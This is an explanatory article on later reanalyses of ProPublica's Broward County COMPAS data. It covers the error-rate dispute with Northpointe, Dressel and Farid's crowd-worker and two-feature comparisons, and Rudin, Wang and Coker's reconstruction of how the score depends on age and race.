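# Later reanalyses of ProPublica's COMPAS data: Dressel and Farid, Rudin and others

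## The Broward County data and the 2016 dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe, a company later renamed equivant, first developed it in 1998, and by 2016 agencies in several US states were giving its scores to judges, probation officers and prison staff. In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner argued that the scores were biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Northpointe rejected the claim, and criminologists, statisticians and computer scientists joined the dispute within months.

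ProPublica also released its data, which Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, described as perhaps the most used dataset in the study of algorithmic fairness. Some of the later research examined COMPAS itself, building on the files, definitions and claims of 2016.

### What the score means

A COMPAS assessment covers 137 items. The defendant answers some of them, and staff take the rest from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to jail and how often the defendant got into fights at school, but none is about race. In its later *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that most items are not used to calculate the risk score and classed them as "needs factors".

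Northpointe's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), explains how the software assigns a score from 1 to 10. The software computes a raw score and ranks it against a norm group, a reference sample of offenders whose raw scores Northpointe sorted and divided into ten roughly equal parts. In one norm group of 7,381 people, raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87. A defendant at −1.3 or below would get a 1, and a defendant above 0.6 would get a 10. Final scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

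The result is a rank, which is easy to mistake for a probability. A score of 4 means that about 60% of the norm group looks riskier and 30% less risky, not that the person has a 40% chance of a new arrest. Agencies can choose among eight norm groups, which differ by sex and by setting (prison, jail, probation or a mixture), so the same raw score can produce different ranks in different places.

The Broward County sheriff's office adopted COMPAS in 2008 to reduce jail crowding. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, and judges saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. The county did not use the scores in sentencing, although courts in Wisconsin did. It is unclear how much they influenced Broward's judges. John Hurley, who oversaw most of the release hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years.

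### How ProPublica built the data

Larson and his colleagues described their method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They discarded assessments from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people with a pretrial score.

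To find out what happened to people after they were scored, the journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state, and matched people across these sources by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75% of them.

Recidivism in these data means a new arrest for a crime that came after the one that led to the score. The journalists left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. Most of their analysis covered a two-year period, which Northpointe's own guide gives for the recidivism score. Arrest is an imperfect proxy for offending because some people offend without being arrested, and police arrest some people who have done nothing.

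ProPublica published the results online in *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, as a database with smaller files. The fullest file Barenstein examined covers all 11,757 pretrial defendants but lacks the information on prison time needed for a two-year follow-up. ProPublica reduced the number to 10,331 by dropping the last 756 identification numbers, for reasons Barenstein could not establish, and another 670 people for whom it had found no matching criminal case. Most later studies use the two-year file, which contains 7,214 people and marks who had a new arrest within two years of being scored. A mistake in applying the two-year rule left too many people with new arrests in that file.

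### The counts behind the dispute

To measure errors, ProPublica turned the ten-point score into a yes-or-no forecast. It classed medium and high scores (5 and above) as "higher risk", citing Northpointe's guide, which notes that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. ProPublica's counts for the Black and white defendants in the two-year file are as follows.

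| Outcome within two years, and score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of a group with a new arrest. It was 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).
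- The false positive rate is the share with a higher-risk score among people who had no new arrest. It was 44.9% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488).
- The false negative rate is the share with a low score among people who did have a new arrest: 28.0% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 47.7% for white defendants (461 of 966).
- The positive predictive value is the share with a new arrest among people with a higher-risk score, which came to 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854).

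The same 805 Black defendants count as errors in both the false positive rate and the positive predictive value. The false positive rate is their share of all Black defendants without a new arrest, while the positive predictive value depends on their share of all Black defendants with a higher-risk score. Much of the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe was about which comparison matters.

ProPublica's headline accuracy figure of 61% is the positive predictive value for all defendants together. Barenstein calculated that 65.4% of all forecasts, including the low-risk ones, came true.

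### ProPublica's two arguments

ProPublica's better-known argument rests on the error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.9% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, almost twice the 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did have a new arrest, 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. The gap in false positive rates remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. The rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a ratio of about three to one.

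Black and white defendants in the county also differed in age and criminal record, so ProPublica tested whether those differences explained the scores. It used logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each of several factors shifts the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. The outcome was a medium or high score, and the factors were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the defendant had a new arrest within two years. The model covered 6,172 people, somewhat fewer than the two-year file, because it required details of each person's original case. Race still mattered after these controls, with a coefficient for Black defendants of 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.6.

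From this result, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The percentage matches the model's baseline case, a white man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest. Under the model, he has a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score, while an otherwise identical Black man has a 25.9% chance, which is 1.45 times as high. The ratio is smaller for defendants with long records because their chance of a higher score is already large. A similar model for the separate violent-crime score gave a figure of 77%.

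Age had a stronger effect than race. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as those in the middle age group. The finding about race holds only if the model correctly captures the effects of age and criminal record, which later critics disputed. Their criticism doesn't affect the error rates, which come directly from the counts and don't depend on the model.

### Northpointe's reply

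Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. It mainly argued that COMPAS predicted equally well for both races, since a higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest at a similar rate in each group, 63% and 59%. A judge at a release hearing knows the defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be arrested again, so on this view the judge needs to know how likely a new arrest is given that score. ProPublica's error rates instead start from whether defendants were arrested again and look back at their scores. ProPublica quoted Northpointe as saying that the incorrect predictions were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

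Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp offered outside support in September 2016 with *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which reanalysed data on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files. Among those with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction of who would be arrested again. At each risk level, Black defendants were slightly more likely than white defendants to have a new arrest, so by this standard the scores if anything understated Black defendants' risk, contrary to the charge of bias.

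Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scale on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had designed it for people on probation or parole. The objection has some force as a criticism of Broward County, but the county gave these scores to judges before trial, so ProPublica examined the tool as the county used it.

Flores and colleagues, like Northpointe, criticized the regression for using a later arrest to help explain an earlier score. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica replied that the model was meant to test whether Black defendants got higher scores than similar white defendants, not to forecast arrests. That is a reasonable answer to the objection about timing, but it does not establish that the defendants the model compared were really alike.

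Another part of ProPublica's response was weaker. It cited likelihood ratios, which measure how far a higher-risk score raises the odds of a new arrest above a group's starting odds. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own counts show the opposite, with rates of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants, because Black defendants had a higher base rate.

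### Why the two standards conflict

Both sides were quoting correct figures from the same table. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the figures had to pull apart. Writing p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, any yes-or-no forecast obeys this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

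Suppose a tool has a false negative rate of 40% and a positive predictive value of 60%, and is used on 100 people with a base rate of 51%. Of the 51 people who are later arrested again, the tool correctly flags about 31. A predictive value of 60% means two wrong flags for every three correct ones, so the tool also flags about 20 of the other 49 people, a false positive rate of 42%. If only the base rate changes, to 39%, the tool correctly flags about 23 people and wrongly flags about 16 of the remaining 61, a false positive rate of 26%. For the false positive rates to be equal, either the predictive value or the false negative rate would have to differ between the groups, unless the tool made no mistakes.

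Chouldechova found this pattern in COMPAS. Its predictive value was roughly equal for Black and white defendants at cut-offs of 4 and above, but its error rates were unequal across the whole range of cut-offs. ProPublica reported in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that three other research groups had reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Chouldechova also reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The predictive value then stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so a higher-risk label no longer meant the same thing for both groups.

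This result makes unequal error rates weaker evidence of a defect peculiar to COMPAS, because any imperfect tool that met Northpointe's standard in Broward County would have had unequal error rates of some kind. The inequality can still cause harm. Chouldechova showed that when a high score brings a stricter penalty, people who never reoffend receive that penalty more often if their group has a higher false positive rate. The equation also takes the base rates as given, and these are rates of arrest. Flores and colleagues wrote that the racial difference in rearrest reflects the criminal justice system as well as the defendants. In The Washington Post (2016), a group of Stanford researchers wrote that the disagreement centered on a "subtle ethical question" about what it means for an algorithm to be fair.

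### What nobody had asked

Because the dispute focused on fairness between groups, the accuracy of the predictions got less scrutiny. ProPublica found that the ten-point score ranked pairs of defendants correctly 66.4% of the time, and noted that this was below the 70% Northpointe had cited as satisfactory. Flores and colleagues, using a related measure on a smaller sample, got 71% and called it strong. Neither side compared COMPAS with anything else, such as an ordinary person's guess or a formula with two inputs, so there was no way to tell whether its 137 items improved its accuracy.

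Northpointe kept the COMPAS formula secret, calling the calculations proprietary. The day before the article appeared, it told ProPublica that the formula included factors such as education and employment. ProPublica used a regression to try to infer how race related to the score without knowing how Northpointe had used age or criminal history.

Northpointe and Flores et al. disputed nearly every step of ProPublica's analysis, but both used its two-year data files without noticing that the rule for including people was wrong.

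## Dressel and Farid's test of COMPAS against untrained people and two-feature models

In January 2018 Julia Dressel, who had worked on the project as a computer science student at Dartmouth College, and her professor Hany Farid published *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. They compared COMPAS with online workers who presumably knew little about criminal justice, and with statistical models that had as few as two inputs. Both did about as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid concluded that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction". That claim, which goes well beyond the one tool and one county they studied, drew most of the criticism.

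### The experiment

Dressel and Farid picked 1,000 defendants at random from the two-year file and wrote a short paragraph about each. It gave seven facts: the defendant's sex and age, the current charge, whether it was a misdemeanour or a felony, the number of prior adult convictions, and the numbers of juvenile felony and misdemeanour charges. A brief explanation of the current charge followed.

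Dressel and Farid divided the defendants into 20 sets of 50 and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw one set, one defendant at a time, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. After each answer, the worker learned whether it was correct and what share of their answers had been correct so far. Correctness was based on arrest records, so a worker who predicted a new crime was marked wrong if the defendant committed one that the police never detected.

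Workers earned $1 for the task and a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right, which is almost exactly the accuracy of COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also mixed in three easy questions, such as whether Earth is the fifth planet from the Sun, and discarded the responses of anyone who got one wrong. There were 400 workers, and twenty of them judged each defendant. A second group of the same size read the same paragraphs with the defendant's race added.

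### How the workers did

The average worker was right about 62.1% of the defendants, and the median worker about 64.0%. COMPAS was right about 65.2% of the same 1,000 people, counting scores of 5 and above as predictions of a new arrest. A baseline of predicting no new arrest for anyone would have been right 52% of the time, since 48% of the sample had one. The error in the two-year file inflates that 48%. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reported that individual workers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%.

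Dressel and Farid then pooled the 20 workers' predictions for each defendant by majority vote, which raised accuracy to 67.0%. Pooling corrects mistakes that only a few workers make, but not mistakes that most of them share. If the workers had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right more than 80% of the time, so the small gain suggests that they mostly misjudged the same defendants. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, found that on average 80% of the workers who judged a defendant agreed.

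The crowd's lead of 1.8 percentage points over COMPAS is too small to show that the crowd was more accurate. Dressel and Farid drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 defendants each, and COMPAS's accuracy ranged from 62.6% to 68.1% in 95% of them.

The crowd and COMPAS also scored about the same on AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Dressel and Farid ranked defendants by the share of workers who had answered yes, which gave the crowd an AUC of 0.71, against 0.70 for COMPAS, according to Motherboard's *Bail Algorithms Are As Accurate As Random People Doing an Online Survey* (2018). Moore's *Data, Algorithms, Fairness, and Justice* put the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor tool with a published formula, at 0.64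 to 0.66.

### Errors by race

Showing workers the defendant's race hardly affected the crowd's accuracy, which was 66.5% in the group that saw it, but it may have changed the judgements slightly. Tan and colleagues turned the votes into a ten-point score and found that white defendants scored about 0.16 lower when workers knew their race, and other defendants about 0.14 higher. Shifts that small could be due to differences between the workers, since each group was made up of different people.

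The workers' error rates differed for Black and white defendants even when the workers weren't told anyone's race. For this group, Tan and colleagues calculated false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 26% and 50%. In the group that saw race, the false positive rates were 41% and 32%, and the false negative rates were 30% and 41%. Only the direction of these gaps is reliable. Small samples probably affected their sizes, since the same calculation gave COMPAS a false positive rate of 31% for white defendants, well above the 23.5% in the full two-year file.

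In a talk that O'Malley summarised, Dressel concluded from this that racial bias is already in the data, whether or not race appears as a variable. The unequal errors are weaker evidence for that than they appear, because Chouldechova had shown that a difference in base rates can produce them. Workers without racial prejudice could have produced the gap by paying attention to criminal records. The experiment could not test whether the records and arrests themselves reflect biased policing.

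### Models with seven inputs and with two

Dressel and Farid next tested how well a formula could do with the facts the workers had. They trained a logistic regression on a random 80% of the two-year file, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The model was right 66.6% of the time with all seven facts and 66.8% with only age and the number of prior convictions.

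They also tried a nonlinear support vector machine, a method that can pick up patterns a plain logistic regression misses, such as a long record mattering more at 20 than at 50. It did no better. Moore reproduces their full results for the 7,214 defendants, from which these figures come:

| Measure | Seven inputs | Two inputs | Nonlinear, seven inputs | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 66.8% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
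| False positive rate, Black defendants | 42.9% | 45.6% | 31.6% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 25.3% | 25.3% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 24.2% | 21.6% | 39.6% | 28.0% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 47.3% | 46.1% | 56.6% | 47.7% |

The two-input model is close to COMPAS in both accuracy and errors. The nonlinear model has lower false positive rates, but only because it predicts fewer new arrests in both groups, and it misses more of the people who were arrested again.

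Farid explained the result in GCN (2018) by saying that prediction had reached a limit. A young person with many prior convictions is high-risk, he said, and "it's kind of obvious". Cynthia Rudin's team had matched COMPAS in 2017 with a few rules on age, sex and prior convictions. But the evidence for a limit covers only the facts in ProPublica's file. Bansak pointed out that new arrests may be inherently hard to predict, or that nobody may yet be collecting the information that would help.

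### Equivant's reply: six inputs, not 137

Dressel and Farid contrasted their two inputs with the "137 features" of COMPAS. The company equivant called this highly misleading, saying that the risk score uses only six inputs, though its statement did not list them. If that is right, the equal accuracy is less surprising. Dressel and Farid told Motherboard that the number of inputs made no difference to their finding, since a two-input formula and an online survey were still as accurate as COMPAS.

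Dressel and Farid tested their two-input model on defendants left out of its training, although the company also suspected that they had built and tested it on the same data, which would have made it look more accurate. They tested it only in Broward County, where a formula fitted to local data has an advantage over a tool designed for use across the country.

equivant went on to claim the result as good news, because an AUC of 0.70 meets what it described as an increasingly accepted standard for such tools. Dressel and Farid accepted the standard and noted that their workers had reached 0.71. Both statements are true. Meeting the standard shows that COMPAS predicts better than chance, but a court deciding whether to buy the tool also needs to know whether it adds anything to a simple formula that costs nothing.

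### The help the workers had

In September 2018, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the experiment had given laypeople an "edge". Two of them, Lowenkamp and Flores, had defended COMPAS against ProPublica in 2016, though all of them said they had no ties to the company that makes it.

Their main complaint was that nearly every fact in the descriptions was a known predictor of reoffending, whereas a judge also hears about family, housing, employment, mental health and the victim's losses, much of which is irrelevant to risk or could create bias. Earlier research had found that people predict violence better when they have a checklist of relevant factors. Sharad Goel, a Stanford researcher who later worked on a replication, made a similar point in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018),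 saying that non-experts can compete with algorithms if someone tells them to "focus on the right things".

Holsinger and colleagues also objected to the feedback, which in effect trained the workers. Judges, by contrast, rarely find out what happened to the people they released. Other complaints were more speculative, for instance that the title "Predicting Crime" might have attracted people with relevant training, or that the bonus might have led workers to look up predictors of recidivism online.

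Finally, Holsinger and colleagues pointed out that COMPAS was more accurate than individual workers, 65.2% to 62.1%, and that the difference was statistically significant. Dressel and Farid had described the workers as "just barely" less accurate. The objection is sound, since a judge decides alone and the average individual is therefore a closer stand-in for a judge than a vote of 20 people. But three points is a small lead for a commercial tool over untrained people online, and the two-input formula matched COMPAS without a crowd or any feedback.

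### The crowd's votes as probabilities

Bansak reanalysed the same answers and objected to the yes-or-no scoring. Courts and agencies often want to know the probability of a new arrest, because they choose among several options, such as release, supervision and detention, and may set a different threshold for each. Their forecasts should therefore be calibrated, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk are arrested again.

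He treated the share of workers who said yes as the crowd's probability and measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of defendants, pᵢ is the forecast probability for defendant i, and yᵢ is 1 if that defendant had a new arrest and 0 if not. A lower score is better. If 18 of 20 workers say yes, the forecast is 0.9, which adds 0.01 to the total if there is a new arrest and 0.81 if there is not. Confident mistakes therefore raise the score a lot. A forecast of 50% for every defendant would score 0.25.

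The crowd scored 0.240, barely better than that. For comparison, Bansak trained two models on the seven facts. Boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, scored between 0.196 and 0.217, and logistic regression scored between 0.203 and 0.222. The crowd was overconfident, in that workers were often nearly unanimous about a defendant when the outcomes did not justify so much agreement. Bansak called the evidence that the models were better on plain accuracy and AUC "limited though perhaps inconclusive".

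Bansak conceded that Dressel and Farid had never presented the vote shares as probabilities, and that vote shares should not necessarily be expected to match probabilities. He also tested his own models rather than COMPAS, whose ten-point score is a rank and not a probability either. His results are a good reason to doubt the verdict on "the entire effort" of statistical prediction, but they do not answer the criticism of COMPAS itself, the product Broward County was using.

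### Rarer outcomes and richer descriptions

Lin, Jung, Goel and a colleague ran the most thorough test in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 Mechanical Turk workers and varied the conditions that critics had complained about. Workers gave a probability on a 30-point scale instead of a yes or no, and only some received feedback.

Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result on the original 1,000 defendants. People with feedback were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and the researchers' own logistic regression 68%. To allow for learning, the researchers counted only the last ten answers from each worker who had feedback. People without feedback were still right 62% of the time, so feedback explains little of the original tie. The choice of facts may explain more, because these workers saw the same kind of short description as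 those in the original study. Lin and colleagues concluded that people can predict about as well as statistical models when they have only a few simple, predictive facts to weigh, which supports the main complaint of Holsinger and colleagues.

Feedback mattered much more when the outcome was rare. Lin and colleagues asked other workers to predict whether the same defendants would be arrested again for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of the defendants.

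| Accuracy on the same 1,000 defendants | Any new arrest (48%) | New arrest for violence (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Predicting no new arrest for anyone | 52% | 89% |

The last row, which follows from the base rates, is needed to interpret the others. COMPAS beat people by 29 points when they had no feedback, but it did no better than a rule that calls everyone safe. The workers did badly because they gave too many defendants a risk above 50%, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. Much of the gap thus comes from overestimating the general level of risk, and it is little evidence of whether people can tell more dangerous defendants from less dangerous ones.

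AUC separates the two problems because it depends only on the order in which people rank defendants. Lin and colleagues found that workers without feedback did worse than the existing tools on this measure too. The clearest evidence came from two sets of records from outside Broward County, with scores from another risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). These records let the researchers add ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use, to the descriptions.

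In one set, of 1,954 people on probation, 9% later went back to prison or jail. Lin and colleagues ranked everyone by risk and checked what share of those who returned were in the riskier half. A random ranking would put 50% of them there. The share was 58% for people who read the richer descriptions, 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' own model. In the other set, of 311 people, 29% of whom were arrested again, the figures were closer together, at 57%, 62% and 66% in the same order. With only the short descriptions, people generally ranked defendants about as well as the models did, but the models improved when they had more facts and people mostly did not.

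Dressel and Farid did not think this settled the matter. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid said that Lin and colleagues had taken the feedback "a little too literally". He argued that the workers began with no experience, while judges, prosecutors and probation officers gain knowledge of defendants over many years. His argument assumes that experience teaches these officials who reoffends, which is doubtful if they seldom find out.

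Dressel's stronger answer was that tools with 65% to 70% accuracy are not good enough for decisions that can keep someone in jail for weeks before trial, even if they beat people. Lin and colleagues had compared tools with people and did not try to say how accurate a tool must be before a court should use it. Goel himself warned in Scientific American against concluding that algorithms are better than humans "and so now we can all go home".

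### Combining people with COMPAS

People and COMPAS were equally accurate, but they were not always right about the same defendants. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), their predictions agreed for 69.2% of defendants. Tan and colleagues, whose count differed slightly, found that both were right about 49.0% of defendants and both wrong about 18.9%. COMPAS alone was right about 16.2%, and the crowd alone about 15.9%. Always choosing the correct prediction when the two disagreed would have given an accuracy of about 81%.

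Tan and colleagues tried to build a model that could make that choice, and mostly failed. Their best combined model had an AUC of 0.60 on the defendants on whom the crowd and COMPAS disagreed. A model with the crowd's score and the defendant's details, but without COMPAS, reached 0.59. Both the crowd and COMPAS relied mainly on prior offences and age, and the defendants they got wrong were similar in both respects to the ones they got right.

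### The dispute in a court's terms

American federal courts admit expert testimony only if it helps the judge or jury. Several commentators have cited Dressel and Farid to argue that risk scores fail this test because laypeople predict just as well. Slobogin (2026) disagrees in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*. He argues that giving participants selected facts and instant feedback "turned the humans into algorithms", and that the work of Lin and colleagues suggests judges would do much worse on their own than with valid expert testimony.

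Slobogin reads more into that work than it contains. He calls the richer descriptions "noisier", but Lin and colleagues included only facts relevant to risk and found that the extra detail barely affected people's performance. They did not test how people cope with irrelevant or distracting information, and called for future studies to do so. Neither experiment set out to recruit judges. Lin and colleagues relied on earlier studies of judges and correctional officers for the claim that tools outperform professionals, and Slobogin's conclusion about the courtroom depends more on that older research than on either experiment with online workers.

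## Rudin, Wang and Coker on age, race and the COMPAS formula

In 2020 Rudin, Wang and Coker published *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, in which they used the ProPublica data to work out part of the secret COMPAS formula. They concluded that the score falls with age along a curve, although Northpointe's manual describes a straight line. They also concluded that ProPublica had based its finding about race on a wrong assumption about age. The Harvard Data Science Review published the paper with six invited commentaries, including one from Northpointe.

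### The documented formula

Northpointe's guide gives the raw score for violent recidivism as a weighted sum:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation/education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The weights are secret. The last three inputs are subscales, each combining several questionnaire items. The general recidivism score has the same form, with subscales for criminal involvement, vocation/education and substance abuse. Each score uses up to 26 questionnaire items besides the two ages. When equivant told Dressel and Farid that the score has six inputs, not 137, it may have been counting subscales.

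Only the two ages can lower the score in this formula. The lowest possible score at any given age therefore goes to someone first arrested at that age whose subscales add nothing to the score. Such people should form the lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age. Their age and their age at first arrest are equal, so the edge should be a straight line with a slope of −(w₁ + w₂).

### The age curve

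The edge turned out to be curved. Rudin and colleagues fitted three straight pieces to it for the general score:

- up to age 33.27: −0.056 × age − 0.181
- from 33.27 to 49.82: −0.033 × age − 0.961
- from 49.82: −0.021 × age − 1.534

The lowest score is about −1.30 at age 20 and −1.86 at age 30, a drop of 0.56, but it drops by only about 0.21 between 50 and 60. From 20 to 60 it falls by 1.49 points, nearly a third of the range of raw scores in the norm group described earlier. The violent score falls even faster at first, by 0.205 a year until almost 22, and it drops more between 18 and 30 than between 30 and 60.

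This reading of the edge assumes that the score is a sum of separate terms and that nothing except the two ages can lower it. It also assumes that the data contain, for most ages, at least one person with the lowest possible value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this last assumption only in part, because they had all four items of the criminal involvement subscale but none of the 22 items on education, work and substance abuse.

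Rudin, Wang and Coker had indirect support for their reconstruction. At many ages, several people shared the same lowest score (up to six for the general score and up to seven for the violent one), which would be unlikely if unseen items were adding different amounts. They also considered whether the curve arose because the data contain more young people, since larger groups tend to have more extreme values. When they limited each age to 150 people, the curve hardly changed. They acknowledged that only Northpointe could confirm the reconstruction.

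Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe that the equation was a "clearly informal description", written for practitioners, and that discussing how to transform the variables was beyond the guide's scope. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker took this as a sign that Northpointe may have transformed age, as they had conjectured. They also doubted that a reader could be expected to know that a printed equation was informal.

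Jackson and Mendoza had a better objection to a second claim, that the curve captures everything age contributes. Rudin and colleagues had tested this claim by subtracting the curve from each score and checking whether age helped to predict the remainder. Age helped very little, but every model in the test also included the defendant's age at first arrest, which is related to current age and could have accounted for its effect. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. The curve does not depend on this test, but it could combine the effects of both ages, since the two are equal for most people along the edge.

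### What remains for race

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve, then tried to predict the remainder with and without race. The other inputs were current age, age at first arrest and the criminal history items they had. The table gives the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and actual values, in raw-score points.

| Model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violent score, without race | Violent score, with race |
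|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race reduced the error by about 2% or 3% in each case. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

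The word "weakly" needs some care here, because a sizeable difference between two groups can still explain little of the variation among individuals. If half the defendants were Black and race were unrelated to the other inputs, the fall in the linear model's error from 0.573 to 0.562 would correspond to a gap of about 0.22 points between Black and other defendants. On the fitted curve, about four years of age makes the same difference for a defendant in his twenties. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the small change in error does not rule out a difference that would matter to a defendant near a cut-off.

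Rudin and colleagues' criticism of ProPublica's regression is stronger. ProPublica grouped defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and assumed that age made no difference within a band. But on the fitted curve, the lowest raw score falls by almost 0.9 points between ages 25 and 45. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. If they were also younger within the bands, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

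Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on 5,759 assessments and also got a large coefficient for Black defendants, 0.521 compared with ProPublica's 0.477. They accepted the number but disputed ProPublica's interpretation of it. They relied on the test on the remainder and did not rerun the same regression with a curved age term, so they showed that ProPublica's inference was unsafe but not how much of the coefficient came from age.

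Rudin, Wang and Coker also did not show that the score is free of proxies for race. Age and criminal history left much of the score unexplained, and they suspected that the missing subscales accounted for a large part of the remainder. One missing item concerns how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage. Answers to such questions may differ by race, but if they were both heavily weighted and closely tied to race, race would have predicted the unexplained part of the score better than it did. Their test also takes criminal history as given, though policing affects it.

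The paper's finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history is less secure. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the plot of the remainder against criminal involvement had a somewhat clearer lower edge. They accepted that cleaner records might allow researchers to work out how COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal history.

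### Other attempts to reconstruct the score

Because the formula is secret, several models can fit the scores about equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) developed a method for this situation in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They measured a model's reliance on a variable by scrambling that variable across people and dividing the new prediction error by the original one. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means its error doubles when the variable is scrambled.

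They then looked for the lowest and highest ratios among all models of a given type whose error stayed within a chosen margin of a good reference model. For COMPAS, this gives a range for how much a well-fitting model could rely on race, which suits the evidence better than a single coefficient. If a model fits well without race, COMPAS could work without race or a proxy for it, but it may still use either.

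Two other groups had published reconstructions in 2018. The law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin attributed roughly 60% of the violent score to age, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018). They found that average scores fell sharply between ages 18 and 30. They were concerned that a judge may see youth as a reason for leniency, while the score counts it as a risk. A judge who does not know how much of a high score comes from age cannot correct for this difference.

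Tan, Caruana, Hooker and Lou used a generalized additive model, which fits a separate curve for each input and adds the curves together. Rudin and colleagues thought this was probably the right form, whereas Stevenson and Slobogin had used only straight-line effects. But they objected that both studies, like ProPublica's, had tried to explain the whole score with the few facts in the ProPublica data. If younger people also gave riskier answers about work or drugs, the effect of those answers would appear in such a model as an effect of age.

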